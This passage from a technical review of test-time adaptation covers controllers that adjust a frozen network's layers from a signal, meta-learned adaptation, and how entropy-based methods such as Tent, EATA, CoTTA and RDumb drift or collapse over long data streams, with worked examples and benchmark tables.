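FiLM(u) = γ · u + β,

where FiLM stands for feature-wise linear modulation. Batch normalisation ends with the same operation, but here the controller supplies new values of γ and β for each input.

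Suppose the adjusted layer has two activations, 1.0 and 0.5, and the frozen weights after it turn them into a depth of 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 metres. The measured depth at that point is 3.5 metres. From these two depths, the controller outputs scales of 1.2 and 1.0 and offsets of 0.1 and 0.2. The activations become 1.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.3 and 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the depth becomes 2 × 1.3 + 1 × 0.7 = 3.3 metres.

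The controller gets its skill from labelled training data, before deployment. Write f for the main network, h for the controller, φ for the controller's weights and z for the signal. Training then looks for the φ that minimises the average of

L(f(x; γ, β), y), with (γ, β) = h_φ(f(x), z),

where x is an input, y is its correct label, and L is the loss that trained the main network in the first place. If the true depth in the example is 3.4 metres, the loss is 0.1. Raising the first offset by 0.01 would raise the predicted depth by 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 would raise it by 0.01. The gradient passes back through the frozen weights in this way, but it changes only φ, so that the controller's outputs will be slightly higher for a similar input.

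A gradient step in use lowers the signal, which may or may not lower the error. The controller's training lowers the error itself and uses the signal only as information, so a controller can learn to ignore a signal that carries none. Yeo (2023), in *Making Computer Vision Models Robust and Adaptive*, a doctoral thesis, gives the figures for depth estimation on corrupted images, where the unadapted error was 5.74:

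| Signal | Error removed by the controller | Error removed by gradient updates to all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.07 | −1.21 (the error rose) |
| Predicting edges | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| True depth at a few points | 4.06 | 2.76 |

With a poor signal the controller does no harm, but it also does almost nothing.

The training loss also covers every pixel, although the controller receives the measured depth of only a few. The controller can therefore learn how an error at one point usually relates to errors elsewhere. Gradient updates at test time minimise the error only at the measured points, and the predictions for the rest of the image change as a side effect.

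Most controllers train on examples of shifts, but Yeo and colleagues trained theirs only on the main network's clean images. For depth estimation, they supplied the true depth at a random 0% to 0.25% of the pixels and added noise to imitate bad measurements, but did not alter the images. The depth controller outputs only offsets because fixing every scale at 1 gave similar results with fewer parameters.

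At test time, the controller adapts the network without minimising a loss or running a backward pass. Yeo and colleagues report that for depth estimation this takes 1.56 times as long as running the unadapted network, while gradient updates take 14.85 times as long. The 1.56 figure probably leaves out the first prediction, since it is less than the time for two runs of the main network. On some tests the controller needed 0.01 seconds to reach an accuracy that gradient updates took about 3 seconds to reach. Speed matters when inputs arrive quickly. *Tempora* scores methods under limits on computing time. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent scored 23.5 under the tightest time limit on a graphics card, below the unadapted network's 61.3, and 79.7 with eight times as much time.

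### Depth from a few known points

The best-known result uses indoor photos from the Taskonomy dataset with common types of noise, blur and weather effects added. The controller cut the depth estimation error from 5.74 to 1.68. Online gradient updates cut it to 1.48 but took about ten times as long.

In this test, Yeo and colleagues gave the controller 0.05% of the correct depth map (about 30 pixels per image) as its signal. They did this to test the controller separately from the quality of the signal, and they also ran tests with depths from structure from motion. The table gives the average absolute errors, multiplied by 100. Replica and ScanNet are two other collections of indoor scenes.

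| Method | Taskonomy, clean (true depths) | Taskonomy, corrupted (true depths) | Replica, corrupted (structure from motion) | ScanNet (structure from motion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2.68 | 5.74 | 6.08 | 3.30 |
| Network given only the known depths, no image | 1.72 | 1.72 | 4.19 | 2.35 |
| Controller | 1.12 | 1.68 | 4.26 | 1.77 |
| Controller trained together with the main network | 1.11 | 1.50 | 3.41 | 1.74 |
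| Gradient updates, reset after each batch | 1.62 | 2.99 | 3.31 | 1.85 |
| Online gradient updates | 1.13 | 1.48 | 3.16 | 1.76 |

The network in the second row never received the image and simply filled in the gaps between the 30 known depths, yet its error on the corrupted images was 1.72, barely worse than the controller's 1.68. So nearly all of the 71% reduction in error was available from the true depths alone, and on corrupted images the main network added little by this measure. It does add fine detail, which Yeo and colleagues show in example pictures, but an average over pixels mostly misses it. They also found that the controller's lead grows when there are fewer known points.

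When the depths came from structure from motion on corrupted photos, the error reduction shrank to 30%, and the controller did slightly worse than the network that received no image. On ScanNet, a new dataset with no added corruption, the controller cut the error by 46% and clearly beat the network that received no image. The ScanNet result is the most convincing of the depth results because a robot could compute the signal itself.

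In practice, a laser scanner can provide something close to true depths at scattered points. According to *ETA* (2025), the scanner data in KITTI cover about 5% of the pixels, a hundred times more than the controller received. But real scanners make errors, and many cameras are used without one.

Yeo and colleagues also trained a single network on the image and the known depths together, and its error on corrupted images was 42.5% higher than the controller's. This is probably because such a network learns to depend on the image as it looked in training, while the controller receives only the prediction and the signal. RNA also worked on a transformer, DPT, where it cut the depth error on corrupted images from 3.76 to 1.56, while online gradient updates cut it to 2.61.

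### Clicks and coarse labels

For segmentation, the signal was between 3 and 25 labelled pixels per class, which Yeo and colleagues drew from the correct labels to imitate a person clicking on the image. Averaged over 15 corruptions at five severities, the overlap with the true labels rose from 34.8 to 51.5. Tent reached 35.8 and gradient updates on the clicks 41.8, while a network given only the clicks reached 29.4. But the advantage over gradient updates shrank steadily as the corruption got worse:

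| Severity | No adaptation | Gradient updates | Controller | Controller's lead over gradient updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 63.2 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 58.1 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 35.8 | 42.9 | 53.5 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 38.7 | 45.4 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 34.0 | 37.2 | 3.2 |

At severity 1 the controller scored above 60.4, the unadapted network's score on clean images. Undoing the corruption alone could not have done this, so part of the gain came from the information in the clicks. At severity 5 with 20 clicks per class, the network given only the clicks scored 43.4 and the controller 45.3. The controller is most useful with few clicks and mild corruption. With three clicks per class at severity 1, it raised the overlap from 48.9 to 55.3, while gradient updates lowered it to 38.7.

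Yeo and colleagues also replaced the clicks with labels the system finds by itself. It retrieves similar training images, matches their small patches to patches of the new image, and copies over the labels of the best matches. On photos of cats with three types of corruption, the overlap rose from 49.0 to 58.0 with the controller and to 53.5 with gradient updates. This method needs no human input, but the test was smaller, and its "correct" labels were another network's predictions on the clean photos.

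Classification gave mixed results. One signal was the true coarse label, which narrows ImageNet's 1,000 classes to one of 45 groups such as "bird" or "vehicle". The other was a coarse label made up of the classes of the 20 most similar training images, found by retrieval. The table shows the percentage of images each method got wrong.

| Method | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
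| No adaptation | 23.9 | 61.7 | 37.2 |
| Tent | 24.7 | 46.2 | 37.1 |
| Controller, true coarse labels | 16.7 | 41.2 | 25.5 |
| Gradient updates, true coarse labels | 24.7 | 40.6 | 36.8 |
| Retrieval alone, no main network | 25.6 | 52.6 | 37.4 |
| Controller, retrieved labels | 24.4 | 54.9 | 36.9 |
| Gradient updates, retrieved labels | 24.6 | 51.6 | 37.0 |

With true coarse labels, the controller gained almost 12 points on ImageNetV2, where no method without such help has gained much. Some of the gain probably comes from ruling out every class in the other 44 groups, which an operator with a coarse label could do without the controller.

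With retrieved labels, which a deployed classifier could obtain, the controller's error on ImageNet-C was 54.9%. Tent had an error of 46.2% without any retrieval, and using the retrieved images' labels directly also gave a lower error than the controller. Tent is therefore the better choice for someone with a corrupted camera feed and no true labels.

### Why training on clean images is enough, when it is

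Yeo and colleagues suggest two reasons why a controller trained on clean images can help on corrupted ones. First, the main network is still slightly wrong on its own training data, so the controller has errors to learn from. Second, a shift changes the controller's input signal less than it changes the image, so the signal stays fairly close to what it was in training. They offer both as hypotheses, but their results allow a partial test.

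The controller cut the depth error on clean images from 2.68 to 1.12, and its lead in segmentation shrank as severity increased. Both results are what we would expect if leftover mistakes matter, since the controller should then help on clean images and help less as errors grow larger and less like those it was trained on. But leftover mistakes were available for every signal, and the controller gained almost nothing with entropy. They seem necessary for training a controller but can't explain how well it transfers.

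The stable-signal hypothesis fits the results better. Corruption cannot affect a true depth or a true coarse label, and with these signals the controller came close to online gradient updates (1.68 against 1.48 in depth, 41.2% against 40.6% in classification). Structure from motion and retrieval both work from the corrupted images, and retrieval's error rose from 25.6% to 52.6%. With signals from these two methods, the controller fell behind gradient updates. A controller trained when the retrieved labels were mostly right probably gives them too much weight when they are mostly wrong.

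The same pattern could also arise because true signals are more accurate than computed ones. Results on ScanNet suggest that stability explains the pattern better than accuracy does, although this is only one dataset. Its depths came from structure from motion and covered only 0.04% of the pixels, but the images were not corrupted, and the controller matched online gradient updates (1.77 against 1.76). A cleaner test would keep the images fixed and degrade the signal by known amounts.

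The hypothesis applies to only one of the controller's two inputs, the signal, since the other input, the main network's prediction, does change under corruption. Yeo and colleagues still found that the controller worked better on average with both inputs than with the signal alone.

In one experiment, Yeo and colleagues trained the controller on images with noise and spatter of known strength, and made it estimate these strengths before choosing an adjustment. The error on corrupted images fell from 5.3 to 4.2, but a version without the estimates did slightly better, at 4.1. They point out that the approach does work for robots. In Rapid Motor Adaptation, a legged robot trained in a simulator estimates properties such as the friction of the ground and adapts to them. They suspect that the simulator explains the difference, because nobody has a comparably complete list of the things that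 can go wrong with a photo.

### Generating weights instead of scales

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) credits the idea to Ha and colleagues in 2017. RNA is a restricted version that outputs only one scale and one offset per channel. For the 64-channel convolutional layer in the earlier memory example, that makes 128 numbers, whereas a full hypernetwork would have to output all 36,864 weights for each input.

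Yeo and colleagues tried a hypernetwork that generated a small corrector for the input image, which cut the depth error on corrupted images from 5.7 to 4.1. A corrector with scales and offsets in its layers did about as well, at 3.9, while adjusting the main network's own layers cut the error to 2.4. Where the controller made its adjustment therefore mattered more than the form the adjustment took. The result also favors adjusting the main network's layers, when they are accessible, over correcting the input as Danda and colleagues did.

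*GeneralizeFormer* generates new weights for only the batch normalisation layers and the final classifier. For each of these layers, a transformer takes the original weights, the features of the current batch and the gradient of the entropy, and outputs the weights to use for that batch. The method therefore computes gradients once per batch but takes no gradient steps. Errors can't accumulate across batches because each batch starts again from the original weights.

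Each round of its training imitates a shift by setting aside one source domain, such as cartoons, training a model on the others, and teaching the controller to generate weights that classify the cartoons correctly. On PACS, this raised a small network's accuracy from 79.6% to 85.5%. Without the imitated shifts, accuracy was 84.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on them. The controller still trained on several styles of image, unlike RNA's.

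| Batch size on PACS | Tent | GeneralizeFormer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| 16 | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| 64 | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| 128 | 85.0% | 86.2% |

The advantage is large for single images and small for big batches, where Tent has enough data to estimate its statistics. The method also took 20 seconds on PACS, compared with 33 seconds for the faster of two versions of Tent. But the eight-layer controller raises the total number of parameters to 39 million, from 11 million for the main network alone. A two-layer version needs about half that total and loses only 0.6 points.

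### Learning where to start

Meta-learned adaptation falls between using a controller and making ordinary gradient updates. The network still takes gradient steps at test time, but its training prepares it for them.

Wu, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization*, applied this to the scales and offsets of the normalisation layers. In use, the method takes a few unlabelled images from a new place, such as a wildlife camera, adapts once on a self-supervised side task, and then throws away the branch that handled the side task. It keeps the normalisation statistics from training, because a few images are too few to estimate new ones. After ordinary training of the whole network, a second phase repeats two steps, each time on one source domain:

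1. It takes a gradient step on the side task, using unlabelled images: (γ′, β′) = (γ, β) − α · gradient of the side loss.
2. It measures the joint loss, main task and side task together, with γ′ and β′ on other, labelled images from the same domain, and changes the original γ and β to lower it.

The training favors a starting point from which a step on the side task also helps the main task. Sun and colleagues needed the gradients of the two tasks to agree, but could only check this afterwards. Here the training pushes the gradients to agree, at least on the source domains.

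An example with a single scale s and two source domains shows the effect. Each loss is the squared distance between s and the value that works best for that task. In the first domain, the best value is 1 for the side task and 2 for the main task. In the second, the best values are 2 and 3. A gradient step on the side-task loss with step size α = 0.25 moves s halfway to the side task's best value.

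| Starting scale | Scale used in the two domains | Average main loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, no step | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 2.5, one step | 1.75 and 2.25 | 0.31 |
| 3.5, one step | 2.25 and 2.75 | 0.06 |

The best fixed scale is 2.5, but taking a side-task step from there increases the loss. Meta-learning would give a scale of 3.5, which is the right starting point for the step even though it would perform poorly without it, with an average loss of 1.25.

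Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier method, ARM, for using the same images in both steps and so teaching the network to adapt to one batch instead of the whole domain. ARM sometimes does worse than ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. On photos from wildlife cameras, their method scored 9.7 points above ARM on a measure that counts all species equally. Unlike RNA, meta-learning needs no outside signal, but it requires several labelled source domains and still requires one backward pass per new domain.

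### Controllers since 2025

Recent work on controllers has moved largely to language models, where the controller's output is a low-rank adapter. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (Khan, Ramji and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller whose only input is the user's question. The frozen model processes the question, the controller converts the resulting activations into an adapter in one forward pass, and the adapted model writes the answer. As with RNA, training changes only the controller, with the objective of lowering the adapted model's loss on known answers. The controller has about 300 million parameters, 18% of the main network's 1.7 billion.

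Unlike RNA's controller, this one gets no feedback on whether the main network's answer was wrong. Khan and colleagues also point out that many different adapters may be useful for the same question, so a controller trained to output a single adapter may learn an average that resembles none of them. They therefore trained some controllers to output a range of adapters, sampling from it at random during training and using its centre to produce the answers. Other versions mix ready-made adapters instead of generating new ones. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and medicine.

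| Method | Llama3.2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter for all questions | 25.2 | 46.0 | 60.6 |
| Controller writes an adapter | 23.3 | 41.3 | 61.4 |
| Same, trained on a range | 27.1 | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Controller mixes ready-made adapters | 36.3 | 50.1 | 67.1 |
| Same, trained on a range | 38.9 | 55.7 | 65.3 |

The plain controller did worse than a fixed adapter on two of these three models. Training on a range corrected this, probably because it favours adapters that still work after small changes. Mixing did best, but the ready-made adapters had already trained for three passes over the data, so comparing it with the other rows is not quite fair.

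Khan and colleagues conclude that a single question contains enough information for a useful update. I am less sure how specific that information is to the question, because when they averaged the adapters for half of a benchmark's questions, the averaged adapter remained effective on the other half.

 This suggests that much of the information concerns the type of question, which a single adapter per task could also capture.

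Other controllers convert a document into an adapter, so that the model can answer many questions about it without processing the text again. *Encode Once, Answer Many* trains its controller so that the adapted model, given only the question, matches the answers of the frozen model given both the document and the question. *SHINE* (2026) also maps a text to an adapter in one forward pass. These controllers store information rather than correct for a distribution shift, but like RNA, they combine a frozen network with a trained generator.

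*FAAST* (2026) computes the adjustment with a formula, from forward passes over labelled examples, instead of using a trained controller. On image classification, it matched gradient-based adaptation with 95% less learning time. Because it needs labels, it can't be used in most situations where a camera fogs up or a hospital changes its scanner.

Yeo and colleagues proposed a hybrid that would use the controller by default and gradient updates when a shift is too severe for the controller. Two later papers each use part of this idea. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that stops adapting while the data are stable and resumes when it detects a shift, although it searches for updates using forward passes instead of gradients. *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter Selection and Update Strength* (2026) adjusts the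 size of a language model's gradient updates according to trends in the model's entropy, the likelihood of the text and the consistency of the answers. Compared with a fixed step size, this raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.0% on unfamiliar tasks and from 83.9% to 85.4% on unfamiliar data.

For depth, at least one later method has returned entirely to gradient steps. *Depth Completion as Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses sparse depth measurements to update small modules in a large 3D vision model, and shares these modules across the frames of a video. It is meant for offline work such as 3D mapping, where small gains in accuracy matter more than a few extra seconds per scene.

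## What updates do over long streams of data

A controller computes a new adjustment for each input or batch, so a bad adjustment doesn't affect later ones. Most methods that take gradient steps work online, building each update on the previous ones, so their mistakes can affect later predictions.

### Collapse

A useless model can reach the minimum possible entropy. With three equally common classes, a model that puts all its probability on class 1 for every image has zero entropy and 33% accuracy. Its entropy cannot go any lower, so entropy minimisation will never move it away from that answer.

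A small example shows how a working model can reach that state. Suppose a model sees three images, one from each of three classes, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Suppose also that adaptation can change only one number, which the model adds to the score of class 1 for every image. This number is a crude stand-in for the shared scales and shifts that Tent trains.

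| Added to class 1's score | Average entropy | Images classified correctly | Effect of a gradient step on the three images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 3 of 3 | none |
| 1 | 0.66 | 3 of 3 | lowers the number |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3 of 3 | raises it |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1 of 3 | raises it |
| 6 | 0.08 | 1 of 3 | raises it |

Below a tipping point of about 1.4, entropy minimisation corrects the bias towards class 1. Above it, each step makes the bias worse, and this begins while the model still classifies all three images correctly.

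A run of similar images is enough to push the number past the tipping point. With a step size of 1, a batch containing only images like the first adds 0.33 to it, and six in a row take it past 1.4. Balanced batches then keep increasing it.

The same thing happens in real networks. *ReservoirTTA* (2025) reports a test that repeated the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C twenty times without a reset. Tent's error was 19.3% in the first round and 87.8% in the twentieth. The unadapted network's error was 43.5%, and random guessing would give 90%.

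*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) analyses a normalisation layer followed by one linear layer, trained to lower the entropy of its predictions. Depending on the noise in the data, this model either adapts and stays accurate, or adapts at first and then collapses. The analysis also predicts that the weights keep growing. They did grow in a real network, but the sharp growth came only after accuracy had collapsed, so it can't be used as a warning.

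### Drift and forgetting

Errors build up before a model collapses. Each gradient step contains some noise, and *ReservoirTTA* estimates how it adds up. If η is the step size and V is the variance of the gradient, the variance of the weights after t steps is about t · η² · V, so after 10,000 steps the typical random displacement is 100 times that of a single step.

Leaving out unreliable images reduces V, but the variance still grows with t. Mixing a little of the original weights θ₀ back in after each step puts a limit on it:

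θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, which keeps the variance below η² · V · α² / (1 − α²).

With α = 0.99, the limit is the variance that unmixed updates reach after 49 steps. The calculation treats the noise in different steps as independent, but in practice a wrong update makes the next pseudo-label more likely to be wrong, so drift can be faster.

Adaptation can also make a network worse on the kind of data it was trained on, which researchers call forgetting. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that adapted networks were consistently less accurate than the original on clean images. This matters when, for example, fog clears and a camera sends ordinary pictures again. A network can also lose its correction for fog while it adapts to snow, and must relearn it when the fog returns.

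Re-estimating normalisation statistics from each batch adds to the problem. A batch containing only cats looks like a distribution shift, and the mean of a small batch is noisy. In online adaptation these distortions also affect the weights, because the gradient steps train on wrongly normalised activations. Smaller batches also mean more steps for the same number of images. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested many methods on five long streams in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. When they cut the batch from 64 images to 10, average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 42.1% for re-estimated statistics alone and from 42.7% to 16.9% for CoTTA. The unadapted network scored 36.4%.

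Streams sorted by class are common. A traffic camera, for example, may record mostly lorries for an hour, and someone could also sort a stream on purpose. The loss of accuracy depends on how strongly the stream is sorted. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared shuffled and partly sorted streams with 1,000 classes, and every method's accuracy changed by less than one point. Their streams were much less sorted than the single-class batches of CIFAR-10 on which re-estimated statistics failed badly.

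### Filtering inputs and holding weights in place

EATA, the method of Niu, Wu and colleagues, trains the same scales and shifts as Tent but leaves out images whose prediction entropy is above a limit. The limit is the same as in EcoTTA, 2.76 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The remaining images get more weight the more confident the prediction is, so one with an entropy of 0.5 counts about seven times as much as one with 2.5. EATA also leaves out images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones, which saves computation and should also limit the influence of a class that dominates the stream.

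EATA then adds a penalty for moving weights that matter on ordinary data:

penalty = λ · Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i°)²,

where θ_i° is the original value of weight i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ω_i measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on that weight. Moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.1 · λ if ω_i is 10, and 0.001 · λ if ω_i is 0.1. EATA estimates the ω_i from a small set of unlabelled images like the source data, using the network's own predictions as labels.

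The operator therefore has to keep some such images, and the penalty slows adaptation. Press and colleagues compared EATA with ETA, a version that has the filters but no penalty. On a stream of 750,000 images, ETA was two points more accurate. On streams ten times as long and of medium difficulty, ETA's accuracy fell to 1.1%, while EATA's stayed at 35.4%. Losing two points on the shorter stream seems acceptable, although the penalty doesn't always work, and the entropy filter lets confident mistakes through.

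### Flat minima and automatic recovery

SAR, introduced in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), also filters out uncertain images. On the remaining images, it searches for weights at which the entropy is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), an extension of the method, defines sharpness as the largest change in entropy that a small change in the weights can cause. If two sets of weights both have an entropy of 0.30, and the worst small change raises it to 0.35 for one and 0.60 for the other, SAR favors the first, where a noisy update does less harm.

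SAR also keeps a running average of the entropy. If the average falls below a threshold, which is a sign of collapse, SAR restores the original weights.

Finding the worst small change to the weights takes an extra forward and backward pass for the images the filter keeps. The recovery rule can also act too late. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with one image at a time in which SAR's error reached 82.0% on foggy images and 99.6% on low-contrast ones, compared with 57.7% and 91.4% for the unadapted network. SAR's error then fell to 37.9% on the next corruption.

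### A slowly averaged teacher

CoTTA (2022) keeps two copies of the network. The student takes gradient steps to match pseudo-labels from the teacher, and the teacher's weights follow the student's slowly:

teacher ← 0.999 · teacher + 0.001 · student.

A bad step by the student therefore changes the teacher very little. CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step, so each weight is restored about once every 1,000 steps. The drawback is CoTTA's long running time, already seen in the comparison with EcoTTA.

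Sójka and colleagues argue that averaging only delays collapse. The share of the original weights left in the teacher after n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from the student, so the student's errors make the teacher worse, and a worse teacher gives the student worse labels.

One experiment used CoTTA's training signal alone, without its random restoration of weights. In one pass through ImageNet-C, a student whose teacher was a running average of the student's weights reached 27.3% accuracy, and a student with a fixed teacher reached 28.8%. Over twenty passes, average accuracy was 7.9% with the averaged teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network.

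A fixed teacher can also limit the student's accuracy. With the complete CoTTA method and batches of 64, accuracy over twenty passes was 52.8% with the averaged teacher and 35.4% with the fixed one. With batches of 10, the averaged teacher gave only 3.8% and the fixed one 27.6%. In another test, an even slower average (0.9999) beat the fixed teacher over twenty passes but fell far below it over a hundred. The best setting depends on how long the stream will last, which an operator rarely knows.

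### A class-balanced memory

NOTE (2022) and RoTTA (2023) handle sorted streams by keeping a small store of recent images, balanced across the predicted classes, and training on it instead of the latest batch. If the store has room for 60 images and the model has three classes, an hour of lorries can fill only about 20 places, and the other 40 still hold cars and buses. RoTTA also takes its normalisation statistics from the store and uses a teacher model with averaged weights.

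The balance relies on predicted labels, so a model that mistakes buses for lorries can leave the store unbalanced. The operator must also keep users' images, which a hospital may not want to do. *ReservoirTTA* reports that over twenty rounds, RoTTA's error fell from 19.4% to 18.4% on CIFAR-10-C but rose from 67.3% to 99.4% on ImageNet-C. A likely reason is that a few dozen images can cover ten classes but not a thousand. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) points out that researchers usually test the choice of stored images only as part of a complete method, which makes its effect hard to judge separately.

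### A saved state for each condition

If fog and snow take turns, one set of weights has to keep changing back and forth. *ReservoirTTA* keeps several sets, one for each condition it has met:

1. It describes each batch by the variances of the activations in the early layers of a separate, pretrained image network. These reflect colour and texture more than content.
2. It compares the description with those of known conditions. If all are too far away, it starts a new set of weights by copying the existing set whose predictions on the batch are most confident and varied.
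3. It updates only the set for the closest condition, using another method such as EATA.
4. It predicts with a weighted average of all the sets, in which close conditions count most.

This cut EATA's error from 55.9% to 51.0% in the twentieth round on ImageNet-C, but took about 30% more time. The extra storage is small because each set contains only the trainable weights. For a vision transformer, storage rose from 0.04% of the model's parameters to 0.7%.

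Separate sets can still drift. When the method was combined with Tent, its error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 38.1% in the first round to 44.0% in the twentieth, although Tent alone reached 99.0%. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) had earlier used recurring conditions to test for error accumulation. Its method, PeTTA, keeps a single model and changes how it adapts when the model seems to be heading for collapse.

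### RDumb and the long-stream benchmark

By 2023 there were several methods for preventing collapse, but tests were too short to tell which of them worked. Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images in each run. Every image has two corruptions, and from image to image one slowly fades as the other grows. They chose the strengths so that an unadapted network's accuracy stays near a fixed level throughout the run, at about 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). A drop in a method's accuracy then can't simply be due to harder images. Each difficulty level has nine runs, which combine three speeds of change with three orders of corruptions.

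They also proposed a deliberately simple method, RDumb. It adapts with the filtered entropy signal of ETA and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It has no penalty and no teacher. The table gives average accuracy on CCC for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted network | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
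| Re-estimated statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Press and colleagues count a model as collapsed if it does worse than the unadapted network, a looser test than whether it gives the same few answers to every input. Only EATA, RDumb and re-estimating the statistics avoided collapse at all three difficulty levels. Re-estimation carries nothing forward, so it can't drift. The signal that Goyal and colleagues derived had beaten Tent on CIFAR-10-C, but it scored 0.4% on the easy runs.

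Resetting works because the model adapts faster than its accuracy decays. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 steps, so RDumb spends roughly a fifth of each cycle adapting again. The reset interval mattered little above 500 steps. On a separate set of corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

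RDumb's lead over EATA is modest on the ResNet-50. With a vision transformer on the medium runs, however, RDumb scored 50.2% and EATA scored 38.5%, below the unadapted network's 42.0%. Strengthening EATA's penalty did not help.

### The same benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Lim and colleagues reran the older methods on CCC along with newer ones, again with a ResNet-50. ROID (2024) mixes the original weights back in as it adapts.

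| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted network | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| SAR | 37.9% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| PeTTA | 36.9% | 22.6% | 6.0% |
| EATA | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| EATA with ReservoirTTA | 51.5% | 42.0% | 7.6% |
| RDumb | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with a reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

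Since RDumb, the best score has risen by two points on the easy runs and about three on the medium ones. There has been real progress on the hard runs, but the best score there is 22%, so nearly four in five answers are still wrong.

ASR, the method of Lim and colleagues, measures how strongly each batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes and resets only when this exceeds its running average. It restores the layers nearest the output first, because errors from wrong labels tend to start there, and restores more layers the further the concentration is above the average. Resetting all layers each time lowered accuracy on the hard runs from 21.4% to 16.0%.

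Partial resets also keep useful corrections. On a stream that repeated four severe corruptions twenty times, ROID with fixed resets scored 35.6% on the first visit and 35.8% on the last. With ASR, its score rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. However, Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings using part of a hard CCC run, which may inflate its CCC results.

Other recent work also resets the network when needed or keeps it close to its original state. *RDumb++* (2026) resets the network when its predictions drift, and tests this on medium runs of one million images, which are shorter than the original runs. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) ties the model to the original network only as far as that network seems reliable. Its nine tests included CCC, and it had the lowest error in all of them except the hard runs with a vision transformer.

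Scores on the hard runs vary a lot between papers. Press and colleagues measured 8.7% for EATA, while Lim and colleagues measured 0.8%, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing methods within one paper. Batch size can also change how methods rank. Sójka and colleagues found RDumb slightly ahead of EATA on CCC with 64 images per batch (37.0% against 36.3%), but EATA ahead with 10 (29.7% against 28.1%). In their tests, complete methods with a fixed teacher mostly avoided collapse on CCC but reached at most 26.3%. A fixed teacher combined with a training signal but no other parts of a method reached up to 31.8%.

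### One image at a time

Many devices receive images one at a time and are not allowed to store them, so they cannot keep a balanced memory, and each gradient step depends on a single image. SEGA, a method by Doloriel and colleagues, hides 10% and then 20% of each image and measures how much the entropy of the model's prediction changes. The average change is the image's sensitivity. If the entropy goes from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.9, for example, the sensitivity is 0.2. Doloriel and colleagues take rising sensitivity as a sign that the model has become overconfident on fragile evidence.

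SEGA restores the original weights when the running average of the sensitivity exceeds seven times its lowest value so far. It also skips the least sensitive images, which saved about 30% of the backward passes. The following errors are for a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, with the corruptions one after another:

| Method | Error | Time per corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted network | 55.8% | 44 s |
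| SAR | 46.1% | 163 s |
| ReservoirTTA with SAR | 42.5% | 237 s |
| RDumb | 40.8% | 87 s |
| SEGA | 37.1% | 224 s |

Most of the improvement came from the recovery rule. Without either control the error was 62.2%, worse than not adapting, and with the recovery rule alone it was 37.7%. The stream had only 75,000 images, a hundredth of a CCC run, but with up to one step per image the number of updates was not so different. RDumb is still a good option for a slow device, because it took less than half the time and its error was 3.7 points higher.

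### What a small network makes easier

When the main network is frozen, a reset only has to restore the small auxiliary network. The original network also stays available for comparison, which EcoTTA's penalty requires.

Small networks also make it practical to roll back to an earlier saved state instead of the original one. ReservoirTTA trains about 38,000 weights per condition in a vision transformer, which take up 150 kilobytes. Saving an auxiliary network of that size every hour for a year would take about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with about 3,000 gigabytes for the whole model. Doloriel and colleagues suggest partial rollback as a way to keep corrections that SEGA's full resets discard.

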